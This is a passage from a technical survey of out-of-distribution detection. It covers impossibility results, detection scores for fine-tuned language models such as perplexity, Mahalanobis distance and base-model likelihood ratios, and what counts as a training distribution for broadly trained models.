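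One impossibility result shows that detection is not learnable when the share of OOD inputs is unknown, some inputs could come from either distribution, and the available models could handle each distribution perfectly on its own. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. If 10% of inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything up to 2 and has an error rate of 5%. If 90% are OOD, that rule's error rate rises to 45%, and the best rule accepts only inputs below 1, with an error rate of 5%. The detector cannot learn the share of OOD inputs from ID examples, however many it has.

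The problem goes beyond setting the threshold. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar results for AUROC, which depends on neither the threshold nor the share of OOD inputs. In the earlier Gaussian example, an AUROC of 92.1% is possible whether the OOD mean is 2 or −2, but the two cases need opposite rankings. A detector trained only on ID data has to use the same ranking for both, so its average AUROC across the two cases can't exceed 85.5%.

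Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can remain unlearnable with any kind of model, even when the in-distribution (ID) and OOD distributions are guaranteed not to overlap. This is because a finite set of ID examples cannot rule out small pockets of OOD inputs between them.

Detection becomes learnable if all ID inputs are separated from all OOD inputs by at least a known distance and the ID inputs lie in a region of limited size. The detector can then accept an input if it is less than that distance from a training example and reject it otherwise. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill the region. This rule resembles the nearest-neighbour detector, which Fang and colleagues say succeeds in this setting under mild further conditions.

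A learnable problem may still require an impractical amount of data. If the ID region is 1 unit wide and the gap is 0.1, ten intervals of width 0.1 cover the region in one dimension, but covering it in ten dimensions takes ten billion cells. Real data usually vary in far fewer ways than their number of dimensions suggests, which makes the task easier. The gap also has to exist in the space the detector uses. Pictures of cats differ from pictures of dogs, but the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave the two animals overlapping features.

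### Can broad pretraining supply the missing features?

A network trained on a wide range of pictures may have learned to tell dogs from cats even if its final task does not require it. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the large DINOv2 transformer. But even with DINOv2, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse still.

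Part of the gain from pretraining may arise because the outliers were already in the pretraining data. Among 54 networks, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied the ImageNet-OOD pictures. Better training on the known classes alone is less dependable, since Krumpl and colleagues found that gains in ID accuracy beyond a baseline level did not reliably improve detection and sometimes harmed it.

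Rozumnyi and colleagues provide a harder test. Their set consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation data that carry a wrong label and belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a freshwater fish labelled "electric ray". With EVA02-L, a strong pretrained network, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO but 65.0% on this set. The best result from any of the eight supervised networks was 64.4%. (The set is unusually difficult because people had accepted the wrong labels when they built ImageNet.)

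They also tested SigLIP2-g, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. Most of its scores below measure what share of a picture's total similarity to a list of names comes from the ImageNet class names rather than the other names.

| Names added to the ImageNet classes | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven output scores) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general lexicon | 68.9% |
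| About 19,600 close relatives of the classes, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The true names of the outliers | 6.0% |

With the true names, the same image features are enough to detect 94% of the outliers. Pretraining therefore largely answers the objection that a classifier discards the information that distinguishes outliers. It does not solve the other problem Li and colleagues identified, that of knowing which differences to look for.

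### Narrowing the range of possible outliers

The impossibility results apply to detectors that must handle a very wide range of OOD distributions. A designer who can rule most of them out has an easier problem. In the Gaussian example, knowing that OOD inputs are larger than ID inputs is enough to choose the better ranking. Training on examples of the expected outliers is a practical way to supply such knowledge.

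But if the assumption is wrong, the detector can be far worse than one built without any assumption. Narrowing the range makes it possible to detect the outliers a designer has in mind, but the objection still applies to the rest. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### When a sign of likely error is enough

Abstention may not require measuring unfamiliarity. Guérin and colleagues would judge a detector by the wrong answers it catches, and the position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* also favours using detectors to check a system while it runs.

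If accepting an answer is a mistake only when the answer is wrong, some of the failures that Li and colleagues report may not be failures. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs drawn from image captions, every output score had an FPR95 of at least 95%, no better than a random score. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels, so the model's answers can still be right.

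The objection about ambiguous photographs also becomes much weaker, because doubt about the label is a good reason to abstain when only one label counts as correct.

When an input belongs to a new class, however, every answer is wrong. The car-and-truck network was about as confident about dogs as about trucks, so a threshold that accepts most trucks also accepts most dogs, and every accepted dog gets a wrong label. The score therefore fails here both as a measure of unfamiliarity and as a way to detect errors.

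## Detection for language models with a known, narrow training set

The BART example showed that a text classifier can correctly classify text from a new source. A language model reads and writes tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. Companies often fine-tune these models on one narrow dataset, such as film reviews, BBC articles or questions about eye disease. That dataset can serve as the reference set, so the earlier definitions of ID and OOD still apply. But texts vary in length, and the model's answer may be a paragraph instead of a class.

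### Changes of style and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which help determine the label, and background features, which are independent of it. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, "beautifully" is semantic and "film" is background. Book reviews would be a background shift for this classifier, which is a kind of covariate shift. A semantic shift occurs when, for example, a news topic classifier receives a story on a topic outside its set of labels.

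They compared MSP with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label is proportional to the product of the label's frequency, the probability of the semantic features given the label, and the probability of the background features given the label. The last factor is the same for every label, so it cancels. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and "beautifully" is nine times as common in positive ones. An ideal classifier then gives both "a beautifully made film" and "a beautifully made book" a 90% probability of being positive. A language model trained on film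 reviews might give "film" a probability of 5% in that position and "book" only 0.05%. Replacing "film" with "book" would then multiply the perplexity of the four-token phrase by $100^{1/4}$, or about 3.2.

The table shows AUROC for a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier and a GPT-2 language model of about the same size. In both SNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

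| Trained on | Tested against | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 points |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | 97.9% | 66.2% | −1.8 points |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 points |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 60.2% | 78.9% | new classes |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | 75.4% | 88.8% | new classes |

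Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and MSP did better on both semantic shifts. A story on a new topic still comes from the same news site and has much the same style, so its perplexity changes little, but it contains fewer of the words that clearly indicate a known topic.

For abstention, the 98.7% in the first row is a drawback. The film-review classifier labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews, so a perplexity threshold would withhold mostly correct answers. MSP's low AUROC is appropriate there. A perplexity threshold would have been more useful on RTE, where accuracy dropped sharply. Arora, Huang and He also tried test sets built to exploit a model's shortcuts, and both scores generally failed on them. Perplexity is especially poor at detecting repeated phrases, because a language model predicts repetition easily.

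### Which summaries and translations to withhold

The natural counterpart of MSP for a model that writes text is the perplexity of its output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) found this measure unreliable in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned a summariser on XSUM, a set of BBC articles with short summaries, and tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity had an AUROC of 42.4%, which means that the output for an unfamiliar article more often than not had lower perplexity than the output for a familiar one. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". If the model gives each token in that stock sentence a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.1. A faithful summary could be worded in many ways, so its tokens might have an average probability of only 0.3, which would give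 a perplexity of 3.3.

Ren and colleagues instead apply relative Mahalanobis distance to embeddings, which are vectors that represent a whole text. They average the last-layer vectors of the input tokens to get an input embedding, and those of the output tokens to get an output embedding. As with images, the score subtracts a background distance, but here the first Gaussian describes all the training examples together and the background Gaussian describes a broad collection of web text. A negative score means that the text is closer to the training data than to the web text.

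Suppose a BBC article has squared distances of 1,000 to the training data and 1,060 to the background, and a CNN article has 1,030 and 1,010. Their squared distances to the training data differ by 30, which is less than the standard deviation of about 45 for 1,024 independent Gaussian features. Subtracting the background distance from the training distance gives relative scores of −60 and +20. Apart from a constant, this score is twice the logarithm of $q(x)/p(x)$, the ratio that the best detector uses, with the density of web text in place of the unknown $q(x)$.

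For outputs, the first Gaussian describes summaries that people wrote, while the second, the background, describes summaries that the model produced from web pages. Comparing the two therefore also picks up the kinds of bad text the model produces when an input is strange.

| AUROC | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news publishers | Reddit stories | Casual dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
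| Plain distance, input | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Relative distance, input | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Relative distance, output | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Linear classifier, input | 99.7% | 95.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The linear classifier in the last row learned to separate BBC articles from web text. It detected out-of-distribution inputs very well, but it gave similar scores to inputs near the training data and inputs far from it. Relative distance scored other publishers' news between the BBC articles and the dialogues, which is more useful to someone who still wants to summarise CNN articles.

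The system has to predict the quality of summaries to decide which ones to withhold. People rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5, and Ren and colleagues compared these ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this correlation is the share of pairs of summaries that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

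| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity is somewhat useful for identifying bad BBC summaries, while distance is almost useless. On the dialogues alone, though, perplexity's correlation was only 0.068. The combined score is the sum of the two measures' percentile ranks. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance scores 115, and one at the 70th and 30th scores 100, so the system withholds the first one sooner. In deployment, the system needs a fixed list of earlier inputs to compute the ranks.

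As the share of withheld summaries rose, summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues were withheld first, and nearly all BBC and CNN summaries were kept until the share passed 30%. Using the combined score gave the remaining summaries the highest average quality at almost every rate. With a correlation of 0.415, many pairs are still ranked in the wrong order (about 29%, if there were no ties), so some bad summaries of familiar articles will not be withheld.

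An English–French translator gave similar results, except that legal texts could not be identified as unfamiliar with any of the scores. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of 38.9% on these texts. Nearly half of their distinct words also appeared in the training data, more than for any other test set. The translator handled legal texts well, so failing to detect them did little harm, and they were rightly the last to be withheld under the combined score.

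### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A fine-tuned language model usually has a base model, the version that existed before fine-tuning. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the base takes the role that web text played for the summariser. The score is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the same text:

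$$\log S(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text less probable, or hardly more probable, and so suggests an OOD input. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on legal documents and then receives a contract and a short recipe:

| | Contract, 50 tokens | Recipe, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, fine-tuned model | −110 | −40 |
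| The same, per token | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Log-likelihood, base model | −150 | −36 |
| Log ratio | −40 | +4 |

The fine-tuned model gives the recipe a higher probability than the contract, in total and per token, because recipes are short and easy to predict. The base model also gives the recipe a high probability, so most of this advantage cancels in the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Fine-tuning raised only the contract's probability.

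The effect is large when the texts differ in length. With long newsgroup posts as ID and single sentences from film reviews as OOD, the likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning the ranking was almost perfectly reversed, while the ratio had an AUROC of 100.0%. On requests to a digital assistant, where the OOD requests resembled the known ones, the ratio reached 91.7% and plain likelihood 82.1%. A method that also used the labels of the 150 known request types reached 98.2%, so labels are worth using when they are available.

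The base model is a good stand-in only for OOD inputs that resemble ordinary language. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which the base model also finds hard to predict. When no spam was used for training, plain likelihood detected spam text messages with an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 86.6% for the ratio. On a collection of company emails, the ratio did better, with 99.1% compared with 72.1% for plain likelihood. When Zhang and colleagues had examples of spam, they fine-tuned the second model on them too, and the ratio's AUROC on text messages rose to 100.0%.

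Short questions contain too little evidence for the ratio to be reliable. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 13.0% for distinguishing mathematics questions from general yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model answer first and then score the answer. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model produced a calculation and answered 30.

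Performance depends heavily on how the answer is scored. The ratio for the answer given the question did best on those yes-or-no questions, at 75.1%, but scored only 0.5% for a legal model tested on questions about everyday physical tasks. Only the ratio for the answer without the question stayed above 50% on all six pairs of datasets, ranging from 61% to 99%. A designer with no OOD examples to test on should choose that version, although a score of 61% is a weak basis for refusing a question.

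### Looking beyond the average token

Averaging a text's token vectors can erase what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, where each token vector has two features. In every in-distribution text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In every out-of-distribution text, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

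AP-OOD (attention pooling for out-of-distribution detection) replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction $w$ and gives token $z_i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\beta w^\top z_i}$, so tokens with larger dot products with $w$ count more. Let $w$ be (1, 1) and $\beta$ be 1. The ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with $w$, so their weights are 98.2% and 1.8%, and the weighted average of the dot products is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so their average is 0. The squared difference from the typical ID value is about 0 for ID texts and 3.7 for OOD texts. The full method sums these squared differences over many learned directions. If $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many directions as features, the score reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

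According to the conference abstract, AP-OOD lowered average FPR95 without any OOD examples, from 27.8% to 5.9% on the XSUM summariser but only from 75.2% to 68.1% on English–French translation. The full text gives slightly different results, with final rates of 4.7% and 70.4%. Most of the gain on summaries came from near-OOD inputs. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, FPR95 fell from 74.2% with the best earlier method to 12.9%.

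Plain perplexity was the best earlier method for translation. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a source sentence leaves a translator little freedom, so high perplexity is more likely to signal a problem than it is in a summary, which can take many valid forms. Ren and colleagues, however, had found perplexity useless for translation. On texts about information technology, its AUROC was 34.3% in their tests and 91.3% in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, although both teams trained a translator of the same basic design on the same collection. Differences in training or in how they generated the translations may be responsible. Given this gap, a designer should measure perplexity on the actual model before dismissing it.

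### How much damage an answer survives

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, test how easily a specialised model's answer changes when they disable parts of the network. They expect a model to store familiar knowledge redundantly, across many units, so that an answer to a familiar question survives more damage. Their detector works as follows:

1. Let the model answer the question.
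2. Pick a layer, switch off some of its most active units, and let the model answer again.
3. Ask another language model, GPT-4o, whether the two answers mean the same. If they do, switch off more units and repeat.
4. Record the fraction of the layer's units that had to go before the answer changed. This is the dropout tolerance.
5. Compare the tolerance with those of held-out ID questions to get a conformal p-value, which is low when the tolerance is unusually low.
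6. Do this for three layers and merge the p-values.

Merging the three p-values requires a correction. If they were independent, flagging a question whenever any of them fell below 5% would raise the false-alarm rate to 14%. Two valid corrections are multiplying the smallest p-value by three and doubling the average. With p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the first gives 0.06 and the second 0.24, so at a 10% threshold only the first flags the question. Both remain valid when the p-values depend on one another, as they will when they come from one model.

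Gupta and colleagues tested an eye medicine model and a mental health model on questions about COVID-19 and questions from medical entrance exams. AUROC improved by 2% to 37% over three baselines, but all three were simpler versions of the same method, such as using a single layer or a majority vote, so the experiment does not show whether dropout tolerance beats perplexity or embedding distance. The false-alarm rate for the eye model stayed within its limit at every threshold from 5% to 50%, but the rate for the mental health model exceeded the limit at some of the higher thresholds.

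The method is also slow. If an answer survives ten rounds of damage in each of three layers, the system has to generate 30 extra answers and have GPT-4o judge each one. The question's format could affect the result too, since a one-letter multiple-choice answer may survive damage differently from a paragraph of advice.

### Scores that measure length

The ranking on newsgroup posts was reversed because each extra token lowers a text's total log-likelihood. Scores computed from a model's internal activity can also depend on length, but less obviously. Suppose 90% of spam messages are longer than every ordinary message, and the other 10% have the same lengths as ordinary ones. Counting tokens then gives an AUROC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, so any score that grows with length will look like a good spam detector.

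Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, controlled for text length by sorting texts into length bins and keeping equal numbers of ID and OOD texts in each. One score based on internal activity, adapted from a method for detecting made-up answers, had an AUROC of 91.9% on spam before matching and 53.0% after, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from length.

Saghir then tested nine features of the model's "trajectory", the path that its internal vectors take from layer to layer, such as how much the vectors change direction between layers and how widely the tokens spread. After length matching, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of these features separated hateful tweets from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 64.4%. Mahalanobis distance from the ordinary tweets, using the same features, had an AUROC of 44.4%, which means it tended to rank hateful tweets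 as more familiar than ordinary ones.

Simple geometry explains the reversal. If a feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the ID texts, a group's average squared distance from the ID mean is the square of the group's mean plus its variance. This is 1 for the ID texts. A group of OOD texts with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.5 averages 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.66, so it scores as more typical than the ID texts themselves, much as the house numbers did under density models. Compared with the ID texts, the real hateful tweets were also centred slightly further from the ID mean but packed more tightly. Spam was both further away and more spread out, and distance detected it with an AUROC of 74.2% even after length matching.

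Five language models of 360 million to 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern of reversals and successes, with one borderline case. Distance also ranked toxic comments and ironic tweets from other collections backwards, scoring 46.7% and 43.5%. Scaling the features to unit length, which had greatly improved image detectors, raised the score for toxic comments to 52.1%, which is not clearly better than chance. In ten further comparisons, distance did clearly better than chance in five, including 79.2% on a new category of Wikipedia article, and the other five were inconclusive.

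Labelled examples can show which direction to use. When Saghir chose the direction separately for each of four tasks using validation data, average AUROC rose from 57.5% to 62.5%. Choosing it this way requires examples of the inputs the detector is supposed to catch. Even then, the corrected score reached only 54.3% on toxic messages to a chatbot.

A designer can test for the length problem by using the token count alone as a detector and then repeating the comparison on texts of matched length. The matched sets may be small. In one of Saghir's comparisons, only 14 of 200 texts per group remained, and the uncertainty interval for AUROC ran from 38% to 80%. If the two kinds of text hardly overlap in length, collecting new examples is better than relying on the few that match.

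## What "training distribution" can mean for a model trained on nearly everything

A company that fine-tunes a model on BBC articles can name its reference set and measure how far a new text lies from it. General-purpose assistants learn from trillions of words, which their developers rarely publish. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as a main reason there has been little research on OOD detection for them, since it is hard to say which data such a model has not seen. One early workaround, described in *LUNA* (2023), was to collect text published after a model's training data ended, but the paper warns that such collections soon go out of date. Newer text also isn't necessarily unusual, since next week's football reports will read much like thousands of older ones.

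Other candidates for the reference set are the pretraining text, the fine-tuning conversations, the tasks an operator expects, and the combinations of skills the model was trained on. For abstention, a candidate is useful only if someone can compare an input with it and the comparison helps predict wrong answers.

### The words of the pretraining text

Hardly any ordinary word is new to a model trained on the web, but some words are much more common there than others. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare the word frequencies $Q$ of a benchmark with the word frequencies $P$ of a training corpus, using the word-level cross-entropy

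$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w).$$

Suppose a benchmark contains only the words "energy" and "enzyme", equally often. If "energy" makes up one word in 1,000 of a corpus and "enzyme" one in 4,000, the benchmark's cross-entropy relative to that corpus is 11.0 bits per word. If "enzyme" instead makes up one word in 16,000, the cross-entropy is 12.0 bits per word.

Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on four corpora, using the same recipe. Lower cross-entropy went with higher accuracy on all ten benchmarks. Overall corpus quality does not fully explain this. On two tests of everyday reasoning, C4, an older web corpus, had lower cross-entropy than two newer, more carefully filtered corpora and produced more accurate models.

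They then kept only the documents in one corpus that best matched the words of seven benchmarks, and trained on the same amount of text as before. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit that cross-entropy fell, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. With a different corpus, the gain was about 8 points per bit.

The measure ignores word order, so "Dante was born in Florence" and "Florence was born in Dante" score the same. It also failed to predict which corpus would produce the better model on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. A bigger problem for abstention is that Kim and colleagues compared the whole-benchmark accuracy of models trained on different corpora. A detector has to compare individual questions put to one finished model, and these results don't show that word frequencies are enough for that.

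### How often a fact appears

Counting how often facts appear in the training data, rather than words, gives a more specific measure of how well the data covers a question. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its right answer (for example, Dante and Florence). BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

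People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about the rarest facts, so the rarity of a fact does not seem to make the question itself harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had previously had many documents, which suggests that having more relevant documents in the training data causes higher accuracy.

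A detector cannot use this count, because computing it requires the right answer. It can only count phrases from the question or from the model's own answer, and these counts are much less informative. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested them on a 7-billion-parameter model with a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. The frequency of a question's phrases separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 60%. On trivia questions, a small classifier that used the model's own probabilities judged whether answers were correct with 77.3% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and adding the counts raised this to 78.1%. The gain was larger on another set of questions, but those results varied widely between runs. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model was repeating stock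 phrases.

Counts are more useful for checking a specific claim. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the two names in a generated sentence ever occur within the same 1,000 tokens of an open corpus. If they never do, the system looks up documents and rewrites the sentence. In one example, a model gave "Anna Żuławski" as the mother of the film director Xawery Żuławski. The two names never appear together in the corpus, so the system ran a search and found the correct name, Małgorzata Braunek.

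With this check and a similar one for rare names in the question, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of a set of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 25.3% for the best earlier method. Counts from the same open corpus also raised the accuracy of GPT-5-chat, whose training data are private, to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative. An open corpus can plausibly substitute for private training data because large corpora resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

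The check can miss a false statement when two names appear together in the corpus but in a different relation from the one the model states. In a sample of wrongly answered questions, it caught only about half of the false sentences, and about 59% to 68% of those it missed were missed for this reason. It can also flag a true statement when the corpus uses another name for the same thing, such as "NYC" for "New York City". Min and colleagues suggest using corpus counts to decide when a model should decline to answer, but their experiments used the counts only to decide when to look something up.

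When newer models can't answer a question about a fact, they have often still stored that fact from their training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if it could also answer four differently worded questions about it. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, it knew 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Reasoning narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

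### What a search of the training data can establish

A few developers publish everything their models trained on, which makes it possible to search for an answer's wording. The best-known tool is OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built for the institute's own models. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data, in about 4.5 seconds per answer:

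1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the ones least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each, merge overlapping stretches, and rank the documents by relevance.

A match proves that the model's training data contained those words. Liu and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that the document caused the answer or that the answer is true. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping matches can create a passage that never occurs as a whole in the training data. If one document contains "the wall is visible from" and another "visible from the Moon", the tool could highlight "the wall is visible from the Moon".

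The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because a model can learn a fact from a paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming only the variables in a piece of code stopped the tool from finding the true source of longer snippets.

### Pictures inside and outside pretraining

Similar problems arise with images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied versions of CLIP pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures and then fine-tuned. For each test picture, they looked for the most similar one in the pretraining data. Similarity to that picture only weakly predicted whether the fine-tuned model would label the test picture correctly.

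A much better predictor was how closely the pretrained model had matched the picture with the text of its correct label. Teterwak and colleagues therefore split the test pictures by this match, calling those above a threshold "in-pretraining" and the rest "out-of-pretraining". The best single fine-tuning method labelled 84.7% of the first group correctly and 57.1% of the second. The second group was harder but far from impossible, since a model also trained on pictures from the test domains reached 75.8% on it.

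Despite its names, the split sorts pictures by how well the model learned them in pretraining, so a picture in the pretraining data could still count as out-of-pretraining. The score is also unavailable in deployment because it requires the correct label. The study shows that fine-tuning often fails to fix what the model learned badly in pretraining, which is a reason to measure what a model learned as well as what was in its data.

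### Fine-tuning conversations and expected tasks

The fine-tuning data are a much smaller reference set. For the largest model that OLMoTrace supports, they contain 1.6 billion tokens, less than 0.04% of its training data. A developer could easily compare each new question with them, although outsiders usually can't.

The fine-tuning set was a natural reference distribution for the narrow models that Zhang and colleagues compared with their base models. But an assistant's conversations cover law, cooking, programming and much else, and have mostly their form in common. A question about Xawery Żuławski's mother has the same form as one about a famous king's mother, so similarity to past conversations is probably a poor predictor of which answer will be right.

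The distribution can also be defined by the tasks the operator expects. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* notes that, in practice, OOD can mean irrelevant to the main task. This is easy to measure because an operator can list the tasks and collect typical requests. But whether a request is in scope doesn't determine whether the model can answer it correctly. A bank's assistant may give a good recipe for soup, which is out of scope, and a wrong answer about mortgages, which are in scope.

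*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) provides some evidence on whether common tasks are safer. Models had to assign standard codes to medical concepts in clinical text, and sometimes invented codes. The researchers counted how often each concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between this frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.04, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation. This suggests that how often a hospital sees a condition is a poor guide to whether the model will code it correctly. The result doesn't contradict Kandpal and colleagues, who counted documents in the training data.

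### Combinations of skills

A question can use familiar words and facts but require an unfamiliar sequence of steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on puzzles built from two operations. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model writes out its steps before the answer.

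A model tested on the kinds of puzzle it had practised got the steps and the answer exactly right every time. Another model practised every pair of operations except shift followed by shift. On that pair, it wrote the right steps but almost never the right answer, and its success rate was 0.01%. When training had not included shift at all, the rate was 0%. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

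But an unfamiliar combination did not always lead to a wrong answer. A model trained only on rotate-then-shift always gave the right answer to shift-then-rotate, though its steps were wrong, because both orders give the same result (ABCD becomes OPQN). The models also learned a new combination quickly when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a bound, under which the expected error is at most the training error plus $2B\Delta$ and a small sampling term. $B$ is the largest possible loss on one question, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test questions never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss. A bound that high holds however well or badly the model does, so it isn't evidence that the model will fail on new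 questions.

They saw similar trends when they fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on the puzzles. Still, training on only two operations does little to make a model learn a general way of combining them, and training on millions of different tasks may do more. Nobody has a list of the combinations that such a broadly trained model has seen. With 1,000 basic skills there would be a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples, so most combinations are probably new to any model.

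In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) also trained a model from scratch to be sure that certain inputs were new to it. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos, and had the model read one character at a time. They then misspelled a growing share of the words. The model's internal activity changed steadily as the share rose, but this experiment did not measure wrong answers.

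Adding typos to 5% of the words in exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. These models must have seen many typos on the web, so even a familiar kind of input can cause errors.

### A misconception and a solved conjecture

Two cases help compare these reference sets. The first is a model repeating the common misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The second is an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. OpenAI released the disproof in November 2026, and it passed the proof checker Lean, as Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) and Gil Kalai in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is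 False* (2026). The entries below are judgements because OpenAI's training data are private.

| Reference set | The Great Wall claim | The Hirsch disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the pretraining text | Familiar | Familiar |
| Claims in the pretraining text | Common | Conjecture discussed, disproof absent |
| Fine-tuning conversations | Ordinary question | Probably unusual |
| Expected tasks | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator |
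| Combinations of skills | Simple recall | Probably new |
| Is the answer right? | No | Yes |

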